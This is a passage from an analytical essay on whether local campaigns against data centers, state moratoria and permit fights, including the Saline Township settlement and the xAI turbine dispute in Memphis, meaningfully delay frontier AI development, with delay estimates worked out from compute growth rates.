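But there is also decent evidence that opposition to data centers is partly opposition to AI. In the same survey, close to 80% of opponents said that all five listed factors, including AI development, had influenced them. The institute later ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge those other facilities on their own pros and cons, but when they judge a data center they are judging the AI industry. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports Pew's finding that living near a data center makes little difference to people's views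 of them, which is odd if they object mainly to noise. *The American people really hate data centers* offers a similar explanation, that people distrust AI, tech companies and big money, and latch onto concerns about water.

A general dislike of AI probably makes people more willing to believe the worst about a data center. But disliking the AI industry is very different from fearing superintelligence, and campaigning doesn't seem to be moving people from one to the other. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers jumped between spring and summer, while the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative impact over the next decade stayed at 39%.

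But recruiting can succeed without most of these people. If 71% of Americans oppose a local data center and 13% of those have specific concerns about AI, that is about one adult in eleven, enough to transform a movement this small. The complaint that nobody asked the residents may be a more promising opening. In a July survey of 2,202 registered voters, ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) found that 77% were concerned about deals made without public input, the same share as were concerned about higher electricity bills. Someone angry that a company decided her town's future in secret is at least partway to objecting that a few companies are deciding everyone's future.

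An organizer could easily test this by inviting the neighbors to a meeting about AI laws a few months after the data center vote and counting how many come. If nobody does, the group has been supplying volunteers to another cause.

### Whether a moratorium crowds out AI laws

Masley worries that the campaigns could make AI laws harder to pass. He imagines one candidate who wants heavy regulation to prevent an AI catastrophe and another who wants to ban data centers, and suspects voters would see the second as tougher on AI. Politicians could then get credit for acting on AI by backing a moratorium, and a later bill to regulate frontier models might seem unnecessary. Schneier and Sanders similarly suspect that AI companies can tolerate losing some data centers and would rather fight over those than over how people use their products.

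Masley considers the natural reply that voters can have both. Sanders's bill is an attempt to give them both, since under its terms the halt could not end without a law on AI products. Annenberg's figures are also some evidence for the reply. Public support for AI regulation held steady as anger about data centers grew, whereas it should have fallen if that anger were weakening it.

Members of Congress have also kept writing AI bills, and had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, much like the review in Sanders's conditions, without waiting for a construction halt. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast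 capabilities grow, which is closer to a pause on AI itself than anything in the moratorium bill.

These proposals rule out the most pessimistic version of Masley's worry, in which moratoria leave no room for anything else. But they don't settle the matter, because none of them is law and drafting a bill is easy for a politician. The real test will come when members who campaigned against data centers have to vote on one of these bills. Masley will have been right if they cite their support for a moratorium as the reason they don't need to vote for the bill.

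## Estimating how much time a blocked data center buys

When a county rejects a data center, opponents of the project can say how many megawatts or dollars they stopped. Someone who wants to delay dangerous AI needs an estimate of the delay in days. The formula for this estimate is short, but the result depends mostly on several guesses.

### Turning lost compute into lost time

Suppose the compute available to AI companies grows at a steady continuous rate g, so that after t years they have e^(gt) times as much as today. A campaign then removes a share f of it. The companies have only (1 − f) times what they would have had, but they keep growing at the same rate. They get back to where they would have been after a delay d, when (1 − f) × e^(gd) = 1. Solving for d gives:

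d = −ln(1 − f) / g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If compute triples every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1, which means compute grows by about 0.3% a day. Losing 1% of compute therefore delays the industry by about 3 days, and losing 10% delays it by about 35 days.

Tripling is an assumed round number, and growth rates differ depending on whether one counts the largest training run, one company's chips or the whole world's. The table shows how much the estimate changes with the growth rate.

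| Share of compute lost | Compute doubles yearly | Compute triples yearly | Compute grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 5% | 27 days | 17 days | 12 days |
| 10% | 55 days | 35 days | 24 days |
| 50% | 1 year | 230 days | 157 days |

At the middle rate, even a campaign that took away half of all AI compute would gain less than eight months.

In the formula, f is a share of all the compute running at the time, which is easy to confuse with a share of the year's new construction. If compute triples in a year, two thirds of what exists at the end of that year is new, so blocking 10% of the construction removes just under 7% of the total. The delay is then 23 days, not the 35 days the formula would give with f set to 10%.

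Construction time shortens the delay further. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data center takes one to three years to build, although xAI finished its Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days. Refusing a permit today therefore mostly removes compute that would have arrived a year or more from now, when the rest of the industry will be much bigger. If the industry's power use doubled every year, a site that would draw 1% of the power AI uses today would draw only 0.25% of the total in two years, and blocking it would delay the industry by about 20 hours.

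AI also improves because researchers find algorithms that need less compute for the same performance, and zoning boards can't block that progress. If better algorithms multiply the value of compute at a rate a, the formula becomes −ln(1 − f) / (g + a). If algorithms improve as fast as compute grows, every delay in the table halves, and losing 10% of compute delays progress by about 17 days at the middle rate.

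Halving the estimate may go too far, though, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and having less would slow that work too. If algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute, the delay would be the full 35 days. The actual delay is presumably between 17 and 35 days, but nobody knows where in that range it falls.

The formula also treats all compute as interchangeable, but losing a frontier training campus might matter far more than losing the same number of megawatts elsewhere. And it assumes that companies don't speed up afterward to make up for the delay.

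### Narayanan's 5 to 10 hours

Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that a state banning data centers for a year would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that nobody builds any of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley thinks this is unrealistic, so he expects an even shorter delay. Masley gives no other details of the method, but running the formula backward shows how much compute the state would have to remove to cause that delay.

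With compute tripling every year, a 5-hour delay means losing about 0.06% of it, and a 10-hour delay means losing about 0.13%. If a state had one fiftieth of a year's construction, banning all of it would cause a delay of about four and a half days, more than ten times Narayanan's higher figure of 10 hours.

His estimate could still be right for most states, because developers build mostly in a few of them and many of the others have little construction to ban. A one-year ban on new approvals would also let projects that already have permits continue. But the estimate looks much too low for a state like Texas or Virginia, and an advocate shouldn't quote it as though it applied to every state.

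### What New York's order might delay

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers. Executive Order 62 halted state permits for those of 50 megawatts or more. Hochul has described the halt as lasting about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline and runs until the state finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

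The order covers less than the word "moratorium" suggests. It does not apply to local permits, and its effect on a project depends largely on which permits the project needs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). It also exempts developers whose state applications were already complete and sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. In June the legislature had passed a broader one-year moratorium with a 20-megawatt threshold, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), but Hochul had not signed that bill when she issued her order.

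Data center developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to New York's grid as of May 2026, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. More than 8 gigawatts of that joined the queue in 2025. The total covers data centers of every kind, with no separate figure for AI. The calculation below counts all of it as AI and ignores the exemptions, so it overstates the order's effect.

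The estimate also needs a figure for the rest of the industry. Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity*, which draws on data from Bernstein Research, puts all the data centers now operating in the United States at 15 gigawatts. That figure is secondhand and probably low, which again exaggerates New York's share. If the power used by American data centers doubles each year, and better chips supply the rest of the growth in compute, they would draw 60 gigawatts in two years, around when projects approved now would open.

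| What happens to the 12 gigawatts | Share of compute lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| All of it would have opened on time, and none moves | 20% | 74 days |
| Only a tenth would have opened, and none moves | 2% | 7 days |
| Only a tenth would have opened, and three quarters of that moves | 0.5% | Under 2 days |
| The same, with algorithms improving as fast as compute grows | 0.5% | Under 1 day |

The first row is an unrealistic upper bound. The tenth and the three quarters are guesses, but some such discount is necessary because developers file requests for far more projects than they will build, and a developer that still wants the capacity will look for it in another state. The order probably buys between a day and a week.

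Even that would be temporary, because if the state finishes its study in a year and starts issuing permits again, most of the missing projects will open late, and the gap will shrink as they do. Some of the delay also comes from local decisions rather than the governor's. According to the Rockefeller Institute, the town of Lysander, near Syracuse, had already adopted a six-month moratorium in May with a proposed 300-megawatt data center in mind. The state order can't add much to that project's delay until the town's moratorium ends.

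At the rate in this example, Narayanan's delay of 5 to 10 hours corresponds to permanently losing 40 to 75 megawatts, or one modest hyperscale site.

### What opponents have stopped so far

Most published totals are in dollars. Understanding AI reports that, according to Heatmap, developers canceled more than 25 data center projects in 2025 after local opposition. The canceled projects were worth more than $50 billion, and 40% of the projects that met local opposition were canceled.

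Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition, uses a broader category and gets a higher number for the same year, $156 billion of projects stopped or stalled (Foroohar, *Is AI the new fracking?*, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026 alone, it counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion (Brookings, *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, 2026). By the summer, Bernstein described 38 gigawatts of planned capacity, representing about $380 billion of investment, as "stranded" by local and state opposition.

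The trend is upward, since one quarter of 2026 nearly matched all of 2025. None of these totals can be used directly in the formula. "Blocked or delayed" counts a cancelled project the same as one waiting for its next hearing. Heatmap's cancellations come to about a third of Data Center Watch's 2025 total. The two use different methods, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much of the larger figure is delay.

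Duplicate applications also inflate the count of blocked projects. According to Common Dreams, a developer who wants one data center may seek permits in four or five jurisdictions. If four refuse and the fifth agrees, a tracker could record four blocked projects even though the AI company lost only some filing fees.

Many proposals were also never likely to be built. In August, developers were asking to connect about 474 gigawatts in Texas, around 90% of it for data centers. That is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott's data center moratorium stirs mixed reactions in Texas*. A campaign that defeats one of the speculative proposals has probably not stopped a data center that would otherwise have been built.

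Other projects would have failed for lack of money. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) attributes the fall in AI stocks to doubts about revenue, not fear of regulation. It cites a Gartner estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. A developer with shaky financing may be glad to have a cancellation attributed to local opposition.

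A financial slowdown would also change the estimate. If compute doubled each year instead of tripling, losing the same 10% would cause a delay of 55 days instead of 35. But a slower industry would need fewer sites, so it could replace lost ones more easily.

Foroohar puts planned North American data center spending by Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and others at around $700 billion for 2026. If opponents kept blocking $130 billion a quarter, and all of that came out of the $700 billion, they would remove about three quarters of a year's construction. By the formula, the industry would then be more than seven months behind.

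There is no sign of anything like that. The two figures measure different things, because a project's announced value can cover many years of building, while the $700 billion is for one year. The companies' plans also allow for some sites falling through.

SemiAnalysis offers a better check. Annoyed by claims that half of the American data centers due in 2026 had been delayed or canceled, the firm checked how much its own forecasts had changed over six months. Its forecast of the capacity that the biggest tech companies would have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%. Its forecast for colocation sites, which landlords rent out to such companies, changed by less than 5%.

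If all of that was lost capacity, the formula gives a delay of 3 to 17 days from all construction problems, including late transformers and labor shortages. The firm sells its forecasts, so it has a reason to defend them, but its customers would notice if half the data centers failed to appear.

These forecasts can't show how the refusals of 2026 will affect later years. Data centers opening by the end of the year got their permits long ago, and campaigners have mostly been fighting projects that would open in 2027 or after. A group that wants to know whether the backlash is causing delay should watch the forecasts for 2028 and be skeptical of anyone who claims to know already.

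### Where a refused project goes

Local opposition may just push data centers elsewhere. Understanding AI gives the example of a developer that withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, and then proposed a similar one about a hundred miles north in Stokes County.

A reader of that article doubted that the second project was a replacement. The reader said that the Matthews site covered 120 acres, while the Stokes County plan covers 1,800 acres beside a coal power plant. The case is weak evidence that projects move if the reader is right, but if the second project did replace the first, Matthews residents helped replace a data center with one on a site 15 times as large.

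People on both sides of the issue expect blocked projects to move elsewhere. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* argues that "if one state doesn't build data centers, another will." AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* says that developers respond to local opposition by targeting neighboring districts with weaker protections, and describes one project that moved across the state line from Memphis. AI Now sees this as a reason for a national moratorium.

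Masley thinks the big AI companies mostly respond to local opposition by going elsewhere instead of fighting it. He estimates that all the data center buildings in 2028 will together take up about as much space as Disney World, so land is no obstacle. Power is scarcer, but when one county rejects a data center, others are usually competing for it. A commenter on the forum post *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool* argues that restrictions on building homes price out poor people, not rich ones, and that AI companies are rich, so they would just pay more.

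The delay depends heavily on how much of the blocked capacity moves elsewhere. Suppose campaigns across the country block a tenth of all the compute companies were counting on. If none of it moves, the delay is 35 days. If half does, it is 17 days, and if nine tenths does, it is 3. Moving also takes time, so a relocated project still causes some delay, but only until it opens.

Those who want to slow AI can reasonably reply that developers can relocate only while other suitable sites remain. When the first county refuses, the developer moves to its second-best site, which may be almost as good. If hundreds of places refuse at once, developers must compete for the few sites with both quick access to power and a willing local government. The later refusals would then set the industry back far more than the early ones did.

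Events in 2026 made this more plausible. Trade groups warned that New York's order would permanently divert investment to Virginia, Texas and Georgia, as Forkast reported. They had an interest in saying so, but the prediction was reasonable. Two of those three states then became less welcoming to data centers. On August 3, less than three weeks after the warning, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told his state's regulators to approve no more data centers until they had audited every one seeking to join the grid. In November, Georgia elected a governor who has called for a statewide halt.

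In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, an August post on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith treats Texas as the turning point. He thought resistance didn't matter much while it was limited to Democratic states, because industries that New York keeps out have long gone to places like Texas. He also thought a few state bans wouldn't affect the progress of AI, which doesn't depend on where the data centers are. That argument gets weaker as more states adopt bans.

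But the country is probably still a long way from running out of sites. Texas ordered an audit rather than a ban, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026), and an audit that clears out speculative requests could help serious projects connect sooner. Even if only a tenth of the data center requests in Texas are real, those come to about 43 gigawatts, nearly three times Bernstein's figure for all the data centers now operating in the country. To create a shortage, campaigners would have to win in most of the states with spare power and keep winning for so long that developers couldn't just wait.

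A shortage of sites would probably show up in developers' behavior before it showed up in any national statistic. Developers who lost a site would no longer be able to find another within a few months, and they would start suing, lobbying and offering much larger payments to keep the permits they had. If they still respond to a blocked project by moving it to a nearby county, campaigners have not yet delayed them much.

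## Choosing between frontier training campuses and all data centers

The delay formula counts every megawatt equally, but safety advocates have more reason to care about the few campuses that train the best models. *Data Centers 2026* (Data Center Richness, 2026) notes that SemiAnalysis tracks 5,000 data centers worldwide. If Masley is right that about a dozen campuses do frontier training, most local campaigns are fighting data centers that don't do it.

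A group could oppose only those few campuses, or it could oppose data centers in general. The argument for general opposition is that companies can move work between sites, and that a general rule doesn't require anyone to know what is happening inside a particular building.

Masley thinks general opposition is a bad trade because he expects it to make AI slower, more expensive and harder for ordinary people to get, while the training runs he worries about continue. The models would keep improving, and the public would have less hands-on experience of them. Restricting service could eventually restrict training too, since AI companies pay for training partly with money from users. But a company that is short of compute chooses what to cut, and it probably wouldn't start with its next model.

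### Are there really a dozen campuses?

The best public data comes from the research group Epoch AI and covers 99 AI data centers. Their combined IT power, meaning the power for the computing hardware alone, is 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%. Epoch measures a site's compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly where frontier training happens, but the size and user of each campus narrow down the possibilities. In Epoch AI's site-by-site data, six campuses with more than 400,000 H100-equivalents have a leading American developer as their known or likely user. Lowering the threshold to 200,000 raises the count to about 17, including a few that Epoch had only projected to reach that size this year. A dozen is a reasonable guess for the number of frontier training campuses.

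The table shows the five largest campuses running in late 2026 and five others that should reach roughly a gigawatt or more. Most of the planned sizes come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, and the rest from its pages on individual sites. Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI.

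| Campus | Chip owner | User | IT power now | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | Running; 1,531 MW planned for 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | Running; 1,925 MW planned for 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | Running at its full planned size |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | Running |
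| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | 636 MW | Running |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | 369 MW | First building running; 2,263 MW planned for 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | 0 | Under construction; 2,064 MW planned for 2029 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | 0 | Under construction; 1,750 MW planned for 2028 |
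| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 0 | Under construction; 1,400 MW planned for 2028 |
| Stargate Michigan | Oracle | OpenAI | 0 | Under construction; 988 MW planned for 2028 |

Masley also says he knows of no frontier training campus that has been blocked. He thinks companies often build them far from angry neighbors, with Colossus in Memphis as the exception. But at least two other campuses in the table have angry neighbors. Ruddock (2025), in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, describes fierce resistance to Hyperion, Meta's campus in northeastern Louisiana. Car crashes rose 600% in a small town nearby after construction traffic arrived, and the elementary school closed its playground as a precaution. Meta kept building, and by September 2026 three of the nine buildings looked complete in satellite images, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*.

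The other is Stargate Michigan, in Saline Township, part of the $500 billion Stargate construction program of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) also mentions a ban on future data centers in Lordstown, Ohio, where the program has a small site that is mainly a server factory. Epoch still counted the site as active after the ban.

Much of the coming frontier capacity will be at existing campuses. Microsoft plans to make Fairwater Wisconsin about six times its present size and won approval in early 2026 for 15 more buildings there, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft's $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026). A campaign that watches only for new sites would miss votes on expansions like this one.

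### How Saline Township said no and got a data center anyway

The developer Related Digital wanted to put a data center on 250 acres of a 575-acre farmland site in Saline Township, which has about 2,300 residents and lies outside Ann Arbor, Michigan. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that residents at a board meeting on September 10, 2025, objected to the noise, light, traffic, and loss of habitat and farmland. The board voted 4–1 against rezoning the land. Its treasurer said the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire department and emergency services weren't ready for it.

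Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later under Michigan's ban on exclusionary zoning. A local government in Michigan cannot totally ban a lawful and viable land use if it has suitable land and there is a "demonstrated need", according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). Saline Township had no industrial areas, which made it vulnerable to this argument. A lawyer for the township's insurer told residents that such a claim is hard to disprove unless the project would severely affect infrastructure.

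The board could fight in court or settle. Its lawyers cited a northern Michigan township that a court had ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, but called that outcome rare. Saline's insurance for zoning lawsuits covered only $500,000, including legal fees, according to The Sun Times News' *An inside glimpse at a no win decision for Saline Township leaders*. One trustee said the township would have had to raise taxes if it had lost. Everyone on the board except the supervisor voted to settle, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*.

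The settlement, filed on October 15, let the project go ahead. In return, the developer agreed to pay $8 million for area fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for community projects, Planet Detroit reported. It also accepted a 55-decibel noise limit and promised not to expand or use water for cooling. The payments total $14 million, or about 0.04% of the campus's projected cost of $37.4 billion in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*. Resident Tim Bruneau thought the township should have asked for much more or refused to settle.

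Opponents kept trying after that. State regulators received more than 5,500 public comments, then approved the campus's power contracts in December (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE's Application*, 2025). In February a judge refused to let a neighbor intervene in the settlement (TV20 Detroit, *Judge rules against Saline Township resident's motion to intervene*, 2026). The developer broke ground on June 1, a few weeks after the township's treasurer resigned in tears at a public meeting (404 Media, *We Will Fight to Our Very Last Breath*). As of August the attorney general was still in court seeking a full hearing on the secret contracts (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval*, 2026).

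The township did get one more concession. Oracle wanted a tax break based on a $43 billion valuation of the project, but the board used the settlement's figure of $4.8 billion, which made the break much smaller.

The refusal lasted five weeks. The developer had planned to start work that fall and was clearing land by early December, so the fight probably caused little or no delay. If OpenAI ends up training models there, a local board did refuse a frontier campus, but Masley is still right that no refusal has stopped one for good.

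A lasting refusal would have set the industry back only slightly. Epoch expects the Saline campus to have 2.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, about twice as many as the largest site has today. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. If that total triples every year, Saline will have about 0.5% of it by the end of 2028, and losing the campus would delay the industry by about two days. OpenAI would lose a lot more, because Saline accounts for about a seventh of the compute planned for the seven American Stargate sites. Blocking a frontier campus can hurt one company without slowing AI much, since a competitor may be just as close to the next model.

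Communities that already have industrial land may be in a stronger position, as Saline's attorney pointed out. But Michigan's next big project, a one-gigawatt Google data center in Van Buren Township, also passed its last major permitting step in October 2026, when the township's planning commission approved the site plan, according to *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026).

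### Outsiders can't always tell what a site will run

Van Buren's data center will be big enough for frontier training, but Google may not use it for that. Planet Detroit's report on the Saline settlement names the developer but neither OpenAI nor Oracle, so residents may not have known whose models the campus would run. Even Epoch AI sometimes has to guess. According to its *AI data centers updates*, in October it listed Meta as the owner and user of an enormous site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and marked both entries "speculative".

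Sites also change users, so a campaign that scares off one AI company may just bring in another. xAI built the first Colossus, and in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. When OpenAI dropped its plan to expand at Abilene, Microsoft took a 900-megawatt site next door.

Companies can train a model across several sites and pause training for part of the day. In 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, had chips in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, according to *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). Most of the chips ran inference, but Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when more people were using its models. Microsoft's Fairwater design also links campuses by network, according to Data Center Map's *Microsoft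 Fairwater 1 Campus*.

Training and inference are becoming harder to distinguish. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and its developer adjusts it to make the successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, even though the purpose is training. A company that has AI agents write code and run experiments for its next model is also using inference to make AI more capable. This overlap is probably the best argument for opposing data centers in general, because a site that never hosts a traditional training run could still help create a dangerous model. Some sites still matter less than others, since many will only ever be used to answer customers' questions.

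### Big campuses may be easier to monitor

Masley also wants to leave the giant campuses alone because they are easier to find. He thinks it is lucky that frontier models need a few enormous sites that give off a lot of heat. If opposition pushed companies to scatter their chips among smaller buildings, governments would have a harder time knowing where frontier models were being trained. If he is right, that would be a serious problem for PauseAI and MIRI, which both want treaties that depend on monitoring.

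Epoch AI's work is good evidence that outsiders can monitor large sites. Its *Methodology* describes how staff find the sites through news, satellite images and company announcements, then estimate their compute from evidence such as cooling equipment and permits. For Abilene, they had blueprints from an air permit application (Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*). Epoch says sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find. Its database covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so much of that compute is already untracked.

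So far, there is little sign that local opposition is splitting the biggest campuses into smaller, dispersed sites. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, despite the backlash. A developer that loses a site for a gigawatt campus usually wants another of the same size. Satellite images also don't show whether a data center is being used for training or inference. Project Rainier would look much the same from above during the day, when Anthropic was serving users, as in the evening, when it was also training. Any serious treaty would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the buildings.

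How much the giant campuses help also depends on how strict the treaty is. PauseAI proposes a limit of 10^25 calculations. A 50-megawatt site as efficient as the planned Saline campus would have about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could do that many calculations in a few days at a third of their rated speed. PauseAI's inspectors would therefore have to watch fairly small sites whatever happened to the big ones. Masley's argument works better for a treaty that only tries to stop models beyond today's frontier.

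Some campaigns could make monitoring easier. Ruddock reports that officials in Tucson, Arizona, kept Amazon's involvement in a proposed data center secret for over a year under a non-disclosure agreement. Residents learned of the project only weeks before the county's rezoning meeting. A safety group could join residents in demanding public permits and an end to such agreements without pressuring companies to scatter their chips.

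### What a size threshold would catch

Outsiders can't verify what a site does, which makes it hard to write a law aimed at frontier training campuses, so legislators use size instead. The table compares two existing size thresholds with two hypothetical ones, as if each applied nationwide and to IT power.

| Threshold | Origin | AI data centers it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 MW, plus typical AI equipment | Sanders's bill | Nearly all the sites Epoch tracks, and many smaller ones |
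| 50 MW | New York's order | Most of the sites Epoch tracks |
| 500 MW | Hypothetical | At least the five largest now running |
| 1,000 MW | Hypothetical | Colossus 2 and New Carlisle |

How a campus's power is measured matters almost as much as where the threshold is set. Saline's planned 988 megawatts of IT power would fall just under the highest threshold, but the 1.4 gigawatts the campus will draw in total would exceed it.

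A threshold also gives companies a reason to split a campus into pieces. To prevent this, Sanders's U.S. Senate bill counts adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites under common control as one data center. That phrase might cover distant campuses that share a private network, although the bill doesn't say so. If New York or any other state adopts a threshold without this rule, it should expect applications for 49-megawatt buildings.

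Better chips will also weaken any threshold set in megawatts. Saline should have about three and a half times the compute that New Carlisle has now, with slightly less power. Legislators who want to keep covering the same amount of compute would have to lower the threshold every few years.

For a group that mainly wants to slow frontier training, a threshold of several hundred megawatts that includes expansions looks best. It would exempt most inference sites and still cover the campuses in Epoch's ranking, but it would not help most of the people now fighting data centers. A 500-megawatt threshold, for example, would allow the 300-megawatt project that led Lysander, New York, to adopt a moratorium.

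## The xAI turbine dispute in Memphis as a worked example

Colossus, Elon Musk's AI campus in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the few sites that safety advocates and neighbors both have good reason to oppose, so an alliance between them should work there if it can work anywhere. Colossus is among the largest frontier training campuses, and tens of thousands of people live, work or go to school near the gas turbines that power it. The neighbors' complaint about the turbines is also much stronger than the usual complaints about water use.

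### From Memphis to Southaven

Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, started converting a former Electrolux building in southwest Memphis in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. The Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced the project that June, Oil & Gas Watch reported. Residents found out from the news, according to Anthropocene Alliance's *How Memphians are holding xAI accountable* (2026). LaTricea Adams, founder of the environmental group Young, Gifted & Green, told the Memphis Flyer that city council members and county commissioners were upset that nobody had briefed them.

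xAI wanted power before the local utility could finish the substations, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the civil rights group's lawsuit against xAI, puts the number at 16 in August 2024 and 35 by the end of March 2025. None had an air permit. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, released thermal images showing that more than 30 were operating, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

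On June 17 the law center sent xAI formal notice that the NAACP intended to sue (NAACP, *Elon Musk's xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution*, 2025). In July, Shelby County, which includes Memphis, issued a permit for 15 turbines, with a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. *Primary documents*, an anonymous online archive of the dispute, dates the permit to July 2 and an appeal by the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green to July 16.

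By then xAI was working on a second, much larger data center in Memphis, Colossus 2. On July 25 an xAI executive emailed Mississippi's environmental regulator about putting turbines in Southaven, just across the state line. The regulator replied four days later that the turbines would not need permits, and the first three arrived on August 1. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval. The data center stayed in Tennessee, about a mile from its new power plant.

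xAI kept adding turbines after that. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) gives a total of 57 in June 2026. State regulators counted 69 in July, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*.

| Date | Location | Temporary turbines | Source of the count |
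|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Memphis | 16 | NAACP |
| March 2025 | Memphis | 35 | NAACP |
| October 2025 | Southaven | 18 | NAACP, from aerial photographs |
| January 2026 | Southaven | 27 | NAACP, from aerial photographs |
| June 2026 | Southaven | 57 | Route Fifty |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 | State regulators, via Scientific American |

xAI's turbines are a better example of displacement than its planned $20 billion data center in Mississippi. When permits became a problem in one state, xAI only had to find another place for its generators. AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums* cites the Mississippi project as one that opposition in Memphis displaced, but both Memphis data centers are still running, so it looks more like expansion.

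### When a temporary turbine needs a permit

The Clean Air Act requires anyone building a major source of air pollution to get a permit first and install the best available controls. In an area like Southaven, the threshold for a major source is 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 Southaven turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which would put them well over the threshold if the requirement applies to them.

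xAI has argued that it doesn't apply. In Memphis, the company's environmental consultant said temporary sources could run for up to 364 days without a permit, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). A lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines, and that more than 364 days had passed anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported. Mississippi's regulator accepted a similar argument. It considered the Southaven turbines mobile because each would stay on a trailer, and temporary because each would leave within 12 months.

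The NAACP replies that a mobile source is something like a truck, which pollutes while it moves. The federal standard for gas turbines treats a turbine as stationary if it isn't meant to travel while it runs, even if it sits on a vehicle. The plaintiffs describe turbines that weigh more than 200,000 pounds and are about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. xAI also laid concrete pads for them and connected them to gas and water lines. The NAACP also points out that temporary use isn't among the 15 kinds of exemption listed in Mississippi's rules.

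Like the NAACP, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) holds that such turbines need permits, and it repeated this longstanding policy on January 15, 2026. Nearly two weeks later, a Floodlight journalist filmed turbines running at Southaven, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. The NAACP (2026) said that Mississippi gave xAI a permit for 41 turbines on March 10, at a hearing nearly three hours' drive from the affected communities. The permit covers none of the 27 turbines already there, which are different models.

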